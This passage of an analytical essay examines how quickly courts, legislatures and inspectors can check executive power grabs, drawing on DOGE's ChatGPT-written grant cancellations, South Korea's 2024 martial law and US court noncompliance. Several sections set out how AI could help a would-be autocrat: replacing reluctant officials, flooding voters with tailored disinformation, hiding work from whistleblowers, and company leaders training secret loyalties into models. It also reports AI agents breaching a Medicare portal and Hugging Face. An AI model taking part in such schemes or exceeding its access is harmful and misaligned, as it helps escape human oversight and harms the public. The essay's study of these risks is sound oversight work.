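Skipping the agency's review saved far more time. NEH's experts assess roughly 5,500 applications a year, so giving 1,400 grants the same scrutiny would take them about three months. By law, officials did not have to repeat the full process before ending a grant, but they were expected to look at how each recipient had performed. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at NEH, could remember only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants. NEH's terms gave organisations thirty days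 to appeal, but the agency told them it was offering no way to resolve disputes.

Even three months understates the difference, because a proper review would probably have left most of the grants in place. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved fast to keep government employees from "dragging their feet". The employees it bypassed were a legal safeguard as well as a source of delay, and DOGE could have bypassed them without AI.

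ChatGPT may not have changed the outcome much, either. DOGE cancelled nearly all the Biden-era grants, including some that nobody had marked as DEI. But ChatGPT wrote a reason for each of hundreds of grants, which let two people with no background in the humanities produce what looked like individual review. The reasons were often absurd, and the notices were nearly identical, so the judge had little trouble treating the cancellations as one decision. Better reasons, sent to each recipient separately, would have strengthened the government's case against a class action.

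DOGE saved those days before the notices went out, when the people who would lose their money had nothing to sue over. If DOGE had been slower, the same court would have faced the same task a week later. The extra week would have helped only if somebody inside NEH had used it to warn outsiders.

### Steel mills, a Pentagon blacklist and the Prussian government

Courts have sometimes decided much larger disputes in less time. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. A judge refused a restraining order the next day, but on April 29 another judge, David Pine, ruled the seizure unlawful and granted an injunction. An appeals court suspended the injunction the following day. The Supreme Court then took the case without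 waiting for the appeals court to rule, and heard argument on May 12. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, it ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Truman ordered the mills returned the same day, and the steelworkers went on strike.

The case took 55 days, and the government held the mills throughout. The companies still got an effective remedy because little had changed by then, as their own managers had kept running the mills. When the Supreme Court took the case, it also barred the government from changing wages or working conditions unless both sides agreed, so the government could not use the seizure to settle the dispute before the ruling.

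A more recent plaintiff, Anthropic, got an order faster, but the order achieved less. In late February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued on March 9, and a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, seventeen days later. The judge delayed the injunction for a week so that the government could appeal. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. A government with two legal grounds for the same action can continue under one even if a court quickly blocks the other.

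In Germany in 1932, a court took longer to rule and the takeover stood. On July 20, Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree from President Paul von Hindenburg to remove the government of Prussia, home to about three fifths of Germans. Papen took charge there as commissioner and put Berlin under military emergency rule. The Prussian ministers had a large police force but decided not to fight, and went to the constitutional court in Leipzig instead.

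That court made its first decision quickly, refusing on July 25 to suspend the takeover while it considered the case. Papen's government used the following months to replace senior officials and police chiefs. The final ruling came on October 25, after 97 days. The judges held that Papen could not strip the ministers of their office altogether, and let them go on representing Prussia in the upper house of the national parliament. But they also held that the commissioner could keep running the state for the time being, including its police, which left the ministers with their titles and almost no power to govern. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis gained control of the Prussian police through the arrangement Papen had created.

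### What made a court fast enough

The plaintiffs who got quick orders knew at once what the government was doing and could prove it from public documents. Truman announced the steel seizure in a broadcast, and the budget office circulated its memo a day before it took effect. The steel companies and Anthropic also had the money and lawyers to sue within hours or days. The humanities scholars received written notices too, but the first lawsuit came a month later, and the notices concealed who had made the decision.

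The Prussian government knew about the takeover from the first morning and had an obvious right to sue, but this did not save it because it had no protection while the judges deliberated. The steel companies had that protection even though a higher court had suspended their injunction, because the mills kept running as before and the Supreme Court froze wages. The seizure could still be reversed when the ruling came, as the timing condition requires. The first provisional order, or the refusal to grant one, can therefore matter more than the date of the final judgment.

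Courts also had an easier time when one order could undo what the government had done. Truman needed only to tell the commerce secretary to give back the mills. The judge in the humanities case could cancel the notices but could not order payment or make up for a scholar's lost year. In Prussia, restoring the old government after three months would have meant undoing many appointments, and the court did not attempt it.

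Higher courts can speed up a case by skipping steps, as the Supreme Court did in 1952, or delay an order's effect by suspending it within hours, as the appeals court did over the National Guard. Judges' deference in emergencies and their limited power to order payment both come from legal rules, so faster procedures would not remove them.

The advantage that a government can most easily take away is early notice, since many executive actions need no public announcement beforehand.

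## How fast legislatures and inspectors find out and act

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, and parliament voted to end it two hours and 35 minutes later. This is the strongest recent evidence that a legislature can stop a power grab in time. But the parliament had two advantages that are often missing: the president announced his plan on television, and the law let a simple majority overrule him. The US Congress usually needs weeks or months to take comparable action, and inspectors may need as long just to learn that something has happened.

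### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol had long been at odds with the opposition majority in the National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament. His martial law decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's own, and put the media under military control. OPB's *South Korea’s lawmakers vote to lift president’s martial law declaration* (2024) explained that, under the constitution, the president should comply if a majority of the Assembly, at least 151 of its 300 members, votes to lift martial law.

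The times below come mostly from Newsday (2024) and The Korea Times' *Timeline* (2024), which differ by a few minutes in places.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| About 11:00 p.m. | Police begin restricting entry to the Assembly |
| 11:28 p.m. | The army announces the ban on political activity |
| 11:48 p.m. | Soldiers arrive by truck and helicopter |
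| Around midnight | More than 150 lawmakers have reached parliament |
| 12:24 a.m. | Soldiers break a window and enter the main building |
| 12:35 a.m. | The speaker opens the session |
| 1:02 a.m. | All 190 lawmakers present vote to end martial law |
| 1:14 a.m. | A helicopter lands with more troops, then leaves |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon accepts the vote on television |
| About 4:30 a.m. | Martial law formally ends |

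Legislators found out immediately because Yoon announced martial law himself. They took about two hours to get enough members into the chamber and open the session, and they voted 27 minutes later. Soldiers began leaving within minutes of the vote, although Yoon waited more than three hours to accept it.

Removing Yoon took much longer. On December 7, nearly all of his party's members boycotted the first impeachment vote, which failed for lack of a quorum. Yoon kept his powers for another week, amid rumours that he would declare martial law again. On December 14, the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes, four more than it needed. This suspended his powers until the Constitutional Court could rule.

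South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon on April 4, 2025, by eight votes to none. The ruling came 111 days after the case reached the court, compared with 63 and 91 days in the country's two earlier presidential impeachments, according to Hong (2025), in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. The court needed six votes to remove a president, but it had only eight of its nine members and would lose two more on April 18. Compliance was quick. The presidential office took down its flag 20 minutes after the ruling, according to Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

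The criminal cases are still going on two years after the decree. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. His crime was sending armed forces to stop the Assembly from working. The judges held that declaring martial law unlawfully was not in itself an insurrection, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026). The appeal verdict is due on January 26, 2027, according to Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026).

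In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for Yoon, mainly for using presidential guards to block his own arrest (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On December 4, 2026, an appeals court reduced his 30-year sentence over drone flights into North Korea to 23 years. The flights were meant to provoke a response that would serve as a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). Such sentences may deter a future president, but only the vote could have protected the Assembly on the night of martial law.

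### What the vote depended on

South Korea's Constitutional Court held that the National Assembly could vote quickly only because the public resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively (translation in Korea Pro, *Full text*, 2025).

Police had blocked the gates to parliament, and many lawmakers, including the 67-year-old speaker, climbed the walls to reach the chamber. Some never got in. Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his drive there and asked citizens to come and help. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) reports that thousands came, and that some blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls. Inside, staff piled furniture in the corridors to slow the soldiers. With 40 fewer lawmakers, the Assembly would have lacked the 151 votes it needed.

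Officers also gave lawmakers more time, though accounts differ on how much. The helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace, and he refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, puts the delay at 40 minutes. Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, used a transcript of the helicopters' radio traffic and found that they were held for only 12 minutes. The longer figure may include time before the helicopters took off. Even 12 minutes could have mattered, since the soldiers arrived shortly before the number of lawmakers at parliament passed 150. Slow boarding also delayed a second load of troops, who landed 12 minutes after the vote.

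Other officials refused or stalled. Yoon personally asked Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, to help find people on an arrest list, but Hong did not. A military lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, advised that the orders to the army's 1st Corps were illegal, and the corps stayed in its barracks while other units sent troops. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers at the election commission, whose servers Yoon wanted to search for signs of fraud, killed time by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store. They took no servers, but the Constitutional Court found that troops there had confiscated staff members' phones and recorded the computer systems.

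South Korea's defence ministry honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders, but it is not always clear who did so. Many South Koreans praised Colonel Cho Sung-hyun for telling troops not to cross a bridge leading to parliament. In August 2026, however, prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. They argue that he had sent troops toward parliament in the first place and did not promptly withdraw them after receiving an order to remove lawmakers. An earlier prosecutor had treated the same conduct as passivity or refusal.

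The national police chief sent officers to seal off the Assembly, as Yoon had asked, but by Won's account he did not follow Yoon's request to help arrest lawmakers. The Constitutional Court later removed him for obstructing the legislature, according to the Associated Press's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025).

The vote could take effect only if people accepted it, and Yoon may not have planned to. A military officer testified to hearing him say on the phone that troops should keep trying to get in even if the motion passed, and that he could declare martial law two or three more times (Asia News Network, *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*). In 1952 another South Korean president ignored an Assembly resolution to lift martial law (Won 2025, *Testing Democratic Resilience*). Won attributes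 the different result in 2024 largely to how citizens, soldiers, police and officials responded. Researchers at GIGA, a German institute for area studies, similarly report that scholars expect a self-coup to succeed only with at least tacit support from the security forces.

### What automation would have changed

Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI played a part that night, but automation could easily have removed some of the obstacles Yoon met. If a computer had cleared military flights on a commander's word, the first helicopters would have landed between 12 and 40 minutes sooner, when fewer lawmakers had arrived. Software with access to phone locations and street cameras could have found the people on the arrest list without help from the intelligence service, though somebody would still have had to arrest them. Machines able to clear a building in place of soldiers would have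 removed the biggest obstacle, but no army has them yet.

Communications were perhaps the weakest point in the Assembly's defence. The army announced controls on the media but took no immediate steps to enforce them, so Lee's livestream reached the public and lawmakers could tell each other where to go. A government could cut off the phone network around parliament without AI, though it would need the phone companies' staff to cooperate. With AI, it could leave the network running and use it to mislead people. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential AI system that floods social media with messages written for each reader, so that neighbours see different versions of the same scandal. On December 3, a few thousand convincing false reports that the Assembly had already voted, or had moved elsewhere, might have kept enough people at home to change the outcome.

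Automation could also let a leader skip the public announcement. Yoon declared martial law on television partly because it works only if many soldiers, officials and journalists hear of it and obey. A leader whose orders go to software has much less need to tell anyone. Without an announcement, the Assembly would have lost the early notice that let it act so quickly.

### The slower tools of the US Congress

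Congress has no equivalent of the Korean vote. The closest is a resolution to end a declared national emergency, which the president can veto. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the two chambers could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not use votes of this kind to override the executive, and Congress rewrote the procedure two years later. It now needs two thirds of both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to keep, while South Korea's legislature needs just over half of its single chamber.

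The table gives the time Congress took in some well-known disputes. They were not all power grabs, and several of the tools failed.

| Tool | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ending an emergency | President Trump's border emergency, 2019 | 27 days to pass both chambers; attempt to override the veto failed on day 39 |
| Impeachment | Attack on the Capitol, January 2021 | 7 days to impeach; Senate acquittal on day 38 |
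| Spending limit | US bombing of Cambodia, 1973 | About 14 weeks from the first House vote to the end of the bombing |
| Subpoena backed by a lawsuit | Former White House lawyer Don McGahn, 2019 | 25 months until testimony |
| Subpoena backed by prosecution | Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, 2021 | 7 weeks to an indictment; 33 months to prison |

Congress can take up to 36 days to pass a resolution ending a national emergency, even under the fast-track procedure in the National Emergencies Act. A committee has 15 days to report the resolution, the chamber must vote within three days after that, and the other chamber then has the same deadlines. On that timetable, South Korea's martial law would have been in force for more than a month before the president had to decide whether to veto the resolution.

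The House can impeach a president quickly. In 2021 it impeached Trump a week after a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol. But his term ended before the Senate trial began, and the Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict, ten votes short of the required two thirds. The Senate has never removed a president. An impeached US president also keeps all presidential powers during the trial, including command of the armed forces and the agencies. Under South Korean law, Yoon lost those powers on the day the Assembly voted to impeach him.

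A simple majority in Congress can limit spending by refusing to pass a new budget, but money already approved may last for months. To withdraw that money, Congress must pass a law, which the president can veto. In 1973 President Richard Nixon vetoed a ban on funds for bombing Cambodia, then accepted one with a later deadline because Congress had attached it to money the whole government needed. The ban worked because bombing is expensive and must be sustained to have any effect. An official who wants to delete records or dismiss staff with software needs very little money, and a spending ban in the following year's budget would come too late.

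Subpoenas take longest because the person who receives one can contest it in court. McGahn testified more than two years after the House first subpoenaed him, by which time the president under investigation had left office. The Bannon case moved faster at first because the Justice Department agreed to prosecute, which it would be unlikely to do against a sitting president.

Procedure causes only part of these delays. Congress passed its authorization for military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with almost no opposition. It is slow when its members disagree, and they usually disagree about a president who leads one of their parties. The Lawfare article on government AI repeats an old description of Congress as "a 'they' not an 'it'", and adds that its members tend to follow their parties instead of defending the institution's powers. A leader can decide alone and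 give an order immediately, but hundreds of legislators have to agree that something is wrong and assemble a majority for a remedy before they can respond. The leader's allies among them have good reason to ask for more time.

South Korea's Assembly also struggled to agree once the danger seemed to have passed. Eighteen members of Yoon's party voted to end martial law, but three days later almost all of the party walked out of the first impeachment vote. AI tools might help Congress draft laws and read documents faster, but they would do little to resolve this kind of disagreement.

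### How inspectors learn of an act

Inspectors general and auditors can usually act without a majority vote, but they have trouble finding out what is happening and often depend on an employee choosing to tell them.

In July 2019 President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent, while the White House was holding back military aid to Ukraine. An intelligence official heard about the call from colleagues and filed a complaint on August 12 with the intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, who found it credible two weeks later. The acting director of national intelligence then kept the complaint from Congress, so on September 9, 46 days after the call, Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that it existed. That was quick for a secret involving the president. The administration released the aid on September 11. In January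 2020, four months after the release, the Government Accountability Office ruled that withholding the aid had been illegal. Trump dismissed Atkinson that April.

Discovery often takes much longer. US soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in March 1968. Congress and the Pentagon received a letter about it a year later from a veteran who had heard about the killings from other soldiers, and the public didn't learn of them until November 1969. The Lawfare article lists My Lai among several scandals that came to light only because an insider spoke up.

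Leaks can also give people the evidence they need to sue. The plaintiffs in the *Clapper* surveillance case had no such evidence when they lost in February 2013. That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked a secret order that required part of the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, one of those customers, sued within a week. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the call-records programme, which had been running for years.

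If AI agents do the work, fewer people will know enough to complain. The Lawfare paper warns that officials may give AI systems their most controversial tasks because the systems will not leak by default. A government would still need some people to write the instructions and maintain the systems, and they could become witnesses. But it is much easier to find a few engineers who will keep quiet than thousands of clerks who will.

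However, AI may leave better evidence than people do. In the humanities grants case, the court could read the exact question DOGE had asked ChatGPT, whereas officials asked about their own reasoning may forget or lie. The plaintiffs needed a court order to get those records. An inspector general has a legal right to an agency's records without a lawsuit and could in principle have read them the same week, but only if the agency had kept them and somebody had suspected they existed.

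### Opaque AI inside official secrecy

Inspectors and legislators have the least chance of finding out in what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box." The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its designers cannot fully explain, and the outer box is national security secrecy. In Rozenshtein's account of the idea, classification hides the details of an operation from Congress and the public, and the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold sensitive evidence in court, can keep judges from seeing them too. Congress has to rely on the executive branch for the information it needs to oversee it.

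Overseeing a secret AI system requires both access to it and the expertise to understand it, and an overseer may have only one of these. A legislator on an intelligence committee may receive a secret briefing on the system but have no staff who can judge whether the briefing is accurate, while an outside expert with the necessary knowledge may not be allowed to examine the system. Rozenshtein suggests an inspector general for AI with both technical staff and security clearances, but acknowledges that inspectors risk capture by the agencies they oversee.

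For most power grabs, getting access to records of how officials used an AI system is probably a bigger problem than understanding how the model works inside. An inspector who wants to know whether an agency used AI to spy on a rival politician needs to see what officials told the system to do and what it did. Both could be in ordinary written records, which the inspector can read without an explanation of the model's inner workings. The judge in the humanities case ruled against the government without such an explanation. The model's inner workings matter more if a developer has secretly trained it to serve a particular person, because the written instructions would then look innocent.

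### The dismissal of inspectors general

On the evening of Friday, January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". The inspectors had overseen many of the largest departments, including Defense and State. Trump did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons for each removal that a 2022 law required.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on February 12 and asked for an emergency order. They dropped that request after the judge, Ana Reyes, criticised their lawyers for calling the matter urgent when they had waited almost three weeks to sue. On September 24, eight months after the dismissal emails, she ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that the dismissals were unlawful. But she refused to reinstate anyone, reasoning that the president could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them all again 30 days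 later.

The notice period was the main protection Congress had given inspectors general, and it failed. It was meant to give Congress a month to object before an inspector general left. A court could not restore that month afterwards, and the month would have made little difference unless enough members of Congress were willing to use it.

After the inspectors general were dismissed in January 2025, their offices kept running under acting heads, with the same auditors and the same legal powers to demand records. The bigger loss may be that acting heads are willing to publish less. Paul Martin, the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development, was not among those dismissed in January. On February 10, three weeks after a freeze on foreign aid began, he reported that the freeze and staff cuts had left the agency barely able to oversee $8.2 billion in unspent money. The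 White House dismissed him the next day. His report was already public, but no official was obliged to act on it.

### AI companies have no inspectors general

Forethought says the leaders of frontier AI projects are among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and warns that a company's chief executive could build secret loyalties into its AI systems that nobody else could detect. AI companies have no inspectors general, so outsiders learn what the systems are doing from the company's own reports, from employees who speak up, or from the people the systems affect.

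In two incidents in 2026, governments took months to find out about a break-in by AI agents or to act on it. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR published an independent investigation in August, so the public knew within weeks. California sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

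The two incidents show how slowly information about an AI system's behaviour can reach the authorities, but nobody has alleged that the agents were helping a person take power. The authorities would probably take longer to find out if a company's leader were trying to hide something. When an agent breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may also notice, whereas a model could have a hidden loyalty for years without acting on it.

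Members of Congress have proposed placing government evaluators inside AI companies, but the proposal is far from becoming law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI as of December 4, 2026. The SAFE AI Act, which would place the evaluators, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. All three proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator that could block dangerous models.

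Evaluators inside a company would be the most useful of these measures against a power grab by its leader. Approval before release would come too late, because the leader could use a model without releasing it. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. At the pace METR measured for recent models, the tasks AI can complete would become about 35 times longer in that time.

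All three proposals would also put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. Its evaluators could warn the government about a company leader's plans, but if the president were part of those plans, the evaluators would be reporting to someone they needed to stop. Congress could give them legal protection from dismissal, but the president fired inspectors general in January 2025 even though they had such protection.

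## Why governments obey courts, and how often they have not since 2025

Governments usually obey judges, even though judges command no troops. Officials have some reason to fear penalties, but the penalties are weaker than they look, and professional habit and public expectations probably do more to secure compliance. Since January 2025, judges have found far more disobedience by the US government than lawyers remember from earlier presidencies. Most of it has been delay and strained readings of orders, and none of it required AI.

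### A general in 1861 and a governor in 1957

In May 1861, early in the American Civil War, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer suspected of helping to destroy railway bridges, and held him at Fort McHenry in Baltimore. Chief Justice Roger Taney issued a writ of habeas corpus, which orders a jailer to bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. The general in charge refused, saying that President Lincoln had authorised him to suspend the writ. Taney sent a marshal to arrest the general for contempt, but the guards did not let the marshal in.

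In *Ex parte Merryman*, Taney acknowledged that the marshal could lawfully gather citizens to help him, but that the army would easily overpower them. He also declared that only Congress could suspend the writ. He had a copy of the opinion sent to Lincoln, who continued the suspensions. Merryman left the fort in July, when the government passed his case to civilian prosecutors, who never brought it to trial.

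In September 1957 Arkansas governor Orval Faubus used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. Faubus withdrew the Guard after a judge issued an injunction, but a mob gathered at the school and the police took the students out for their safety. On September 24 President Dwight Eisenhower took control of the Arkansas Guard and sent about a thousand soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division, who escorted the students into class the next morning.

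The judges in Little Rock had no more force of their own than Taney did. They prevailed because the president backed them, despite his doubts about the pace of desegregation. A court facing a rebellious governor or company leader can hope for the same help. If the president disobeys, the court has no larger force to call on and must rely on people inside the government deciding to comply.

### Penalties that higher courts rarely allow

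The most obvious reason for an official to obey a court is the threat of contempt. For *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), the law professor Nicholas Parrillo studied thousands of federal court opinions and the case files behind them. He found that judges were willing to hold agencies and their leaders in contempt. But when judges tried to impose penalties, higher courts blocked them in all but a few minor cases, sometimes just before an official was due to go to jail.

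In 2002, for example, a judge found Interior Secretary Gale Norton in contempt in a long dispute over money that the government held in trust for Native Americans. An appeals court overturned the finding less than a year later, in 2003.

Parrillo also notes that higher courts avoid declaring such penalties unlawful in general, so an official can never be certain of escaping one. A finding of contempt hurts even without a penalty, because officials and their lawyers belong to professional circles that regard disobeying a court as disgraceful. Parrillo concludes that contempt deters them mainly through shame. Contempt therefore has much less effect on an official whose colleagues and political allies admire defiance.

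Physical enforcement is also uncertain. The US Marshals Service must by law carry out federal courts' orders, but the president appoints the marshal for each district and the attorney general directs the service. If a judge told marshals to arrest a cabinet secretary and the attorney general told them not to, they would have to choose whom to obey. A judge could appoint deputies from outside the government, as Noll suggests, but they would have no better chance of getting into a guarded building than Taney's marshal had.

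Officials may also fear being prosecuted after their leader leaves office, as several people who helped President Yoon were in South Korea. In the United States, subordinates do not share the broad immunity for official acts that the Supreme Court recognised for former presidents in *Trump v. United States* (2024), but a president can pardon them before leaving office. A pardon cannot stop a state from taking away a lawyer's licence, so government lawyers have somewhat more to lose than the officials they advise.

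### Professional habits and judges' trust

Those lawyers are important because agencies usually learn from them what an order requires. For decades Justice Department lawyers expected to tell judges the truth and to tell agencies to comply, and officials who wanted to do otherwise had to overcome their objections. That restraint has weakened. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reports that many veteran lawyers have left the department during Trump's second term. One of them, Erez Reuveni, admitted in court in April 2025 that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake. The department put Reuveni on leave the next day and later dismissed him, which showed other lawyers that they could lose their jobs for similar candor.

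Disobedience does weaken the government's position in later cases. US courts normally apply a "presumption of regularity", assuming that officials have done their duty properly and given their real reasons unless there is clear evidence otherwise. This spares the government from having to hand over documents or send officials to testify. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026), a study by the online law journal Just Security, collects statements by judges who no longer make that assumption. One of them, Judge McMahon, ordered the government in December 2025 to produce DOGE's records in the humanities case, ruling that the presumption no longer applies when the government leaves out material its officials had in front of them.

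A government that appears in thousands of cases a year ought to care about this loss of trust. But the damage builds slowly, case by case, and a leader who expects to secure permanent power within a few months may not care.

### When voters punish disobedience

The political scientist Georg Vanberg, in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005), explains obedience as a calculation about voters. A simplified version of the model needs three quantities. Let *b* be what a government gains by evading a ruling, *c* the political damage if the public punishes it, and *p* the chance that the public notices. The government complies when

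*p* × *c* > *b*

If a government would gain 10 from evading a ruling and lose 40 from public anger, it complies only if voters have more than a one in four chance of noticing. A court therefore needs enough public support that people would be angry if the government defied it, and those people must be able to see what the government is doing. Vanberg argues that judges tend to avoid rulings they expect the government to evade. If so, a low rate of disobedience may partly reflect judges' caution.

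Voters who see a government evade a court ruling may still not punish it if they dislike the ruling. In 1995 Germany's constitutional court struck down a Bavarian rule that every classroom in a state primary school must display a cross. The ruling was unpopular in Bavaria, and the state soon passed a law that put crosses back in classrooms, with a procedure for parents who objected. Bavarian voters could all see this, but few wanted to punish the government for it.

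In many American disputes, evasion of a court order is hard to notice. In December 2025 a judge barred the US Education Department from discontinuing grants that paid for school psychologists and social workers. The department then limited initial funding to six months, which California and 15 other states called a way around the injunction. The department replied that the injunction did not forbid such a limit. By May 2026 some school districts had issued layoff notices. Very few voters will read the injunction and the grant rules, which they would have to do to know who was right.

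### A ruling as a shared signal

Public anger also has to be organised. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) treats this as a coordination problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader can take something worth 3 from each of two groups, a group loses 1 by resisting, and the leader fails only if both resist.

| | The other group resists | The other group stays quiet |
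|---|---|---|
| This group resists | Loses 1 | Loses 4 |
| This group stays quiet | Loses 3 | Loses 3 |

Each group should resist if it expects the other to resist, and stay quiet otherwise. Both outcomes are stable, so two societies with the same laws and the same opinions can end up with very different governments.

A clever leader takes from only one of two groups, and may share the proceeds with the other. The favoured group then loses nothing by staying quiet and would have to make a sacrifice to help, so it will help only if it expects the first group to defend it when the leader targets it in turn. The groups may also disagree about what the leader is entitled to do, which makes it hard for either to predict how the other will react.

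Weingast's solution is a line that both groups recognise in advance, such as a written constitution or a pact between parties. Later scholars, including the law professor David Law in *A Theory of Judicial Power and Judicial Review* (2009), extended the idea to courts. Constitutions are vague, but a court's ruling settles whether a particular act crossed the line. The ruling is also public, so each official, soldier or voter knows that the others have heard of it. The coup plotters' radio announcement does the opposite by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already given in.

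A court ruling fails as a signal if half the audience thinks the judge is on the other side. Democratic presidents appointed 22 of the judges the Associated Press identified as finding violations by the Trump administration, and Republican presidents appointed seven. The administration's supporters can dismiss the 22 as opponents, but the seven are harder to dismiss. A ruling also can only influence people who still have a choice to make, which is a problem if software carries out the orders.

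### How often the government has disobeyed

Several organisations have counted violations since January 2025. They used different methods and counted many of the same cases, so their totals can't be added together.

The best count of noncompliance in disputes over government policy is Thanawala (2026), *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, an Associated Press review of hundreds of pages of court records. In the first 15 months of Trump's second term, district judges found that the administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which a court had blocked it at least temporarily. The subjects included mass layoffs, deportations and spending cuts. The count excludes four cases in which judges criticised the government's response without clearly finding a violation in writing.

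The administration eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. In 15 of the 31, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's efforts to correct or punish the violation, or did both. About six lawsuits fall into neither group, or more if the two groups overlap.

Officials refused court orders outright less often than they tried a new version of the forbidden act. For example, a judge barred the Department of Homeland Security from giving disaster money only to states that cooperated on immigration. The department kept the condition on some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overturned the injunction. The judge, a George W. Bush appointee, called this "ham-handed" and an attempt to bully the states.

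Just Security counted a similar number of policy cases, 34 by mid-March 2026, but used a looser test. It included cases in which judges expressed concern about noncompliance as well as those in which they formally found it.

The numbers are much larger for people challenging their own immigration detention. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026), compiled for the legal publication Lawfare, covers 300 cases from 20 court districts, found by April 2026. Pompilio and Wittes used Claude to write programs that searched federal court records for likely cases, then checked each one themselves and kept only those in which a judge had found a violation. Nearly two thirds of the 300 came from Minnesota, where the government had made mass arrests. The table shows the main types, and one case can appear in several rows.

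| What the government did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Failed to file a document, or filed it late | 143 |
| Failed to release someone on time | 110 |
| Added conditions to a release | 50 |
| Moved someone out of the district | 49 |
| Failed to return belongings | 49 |
| Failed to bring someone back to the district | 36 |
| Withheld evidence | 33 |
| Failed to hold a bail hearing | 30 |
| Deported someone | 8 |

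Some of these violations were trivial, such as a report that arrived a day late, but others were more serious. In January 2026 a judge ordered the release of Alberto Castaneda Mondragon, whom immigration officers were guarding in a Minnesota hospital bed while he recovered from multiple skull fractures. The government missed the deadline to confirm the release. Two days later the judge gave it one hour to promise to release him or face a contempt hearing, and its answer that day apparently satisfied the court.

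Judges typically repeated their orders and threatened fines or contempt, and the government eventually complied in almost every case. Judges rarely made contempt findings. The Minnesota judges never used criminal contempt, and most cases closed without anyone identifying the officials responsible. This fits Parrillo's account of courts obtaining compliance without penalties, though it took a great many threats.

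Lawfare's total had reached 1,444 by December 2026 (Pompilio, 2026, *1,444 Cases*). Some of this fivefold growth in eight months must come from better searching rather than more disobedience, because Lawfare added 56 older cases that it had missed within four days of publishing its first list. Just Security separately counted at least 740 detention cases by June 2026. Both projects draw on lists from Minnesota and New Jersey, where a judge and the Justice Department had already collected violations.

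The share of orders the government disobeyed is harder to estimate. Detained immigrants had filed 100,793 habeas petitions by December 1, 2026 (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026, *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants*). Lawfare's 1,444 cases are about 1.4 percent of that. But many petitions never led to an order the government could violate, and nobody has found every violation, so the true rate is probably higher. A Justice Department review of 547 cases in New Jersey, recorded by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, found 52 violations, or one for every ten or eleven cases. A judge there later called the department's list incomplete, but New Jersey may be worse than average.

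### The deportation flights of March 2025

In most of the detention cases, the judge could still correct the violation later. In the best-known case of alleged defiance, the judge could correct far less, because the government put the people concerned in a foreign prison.

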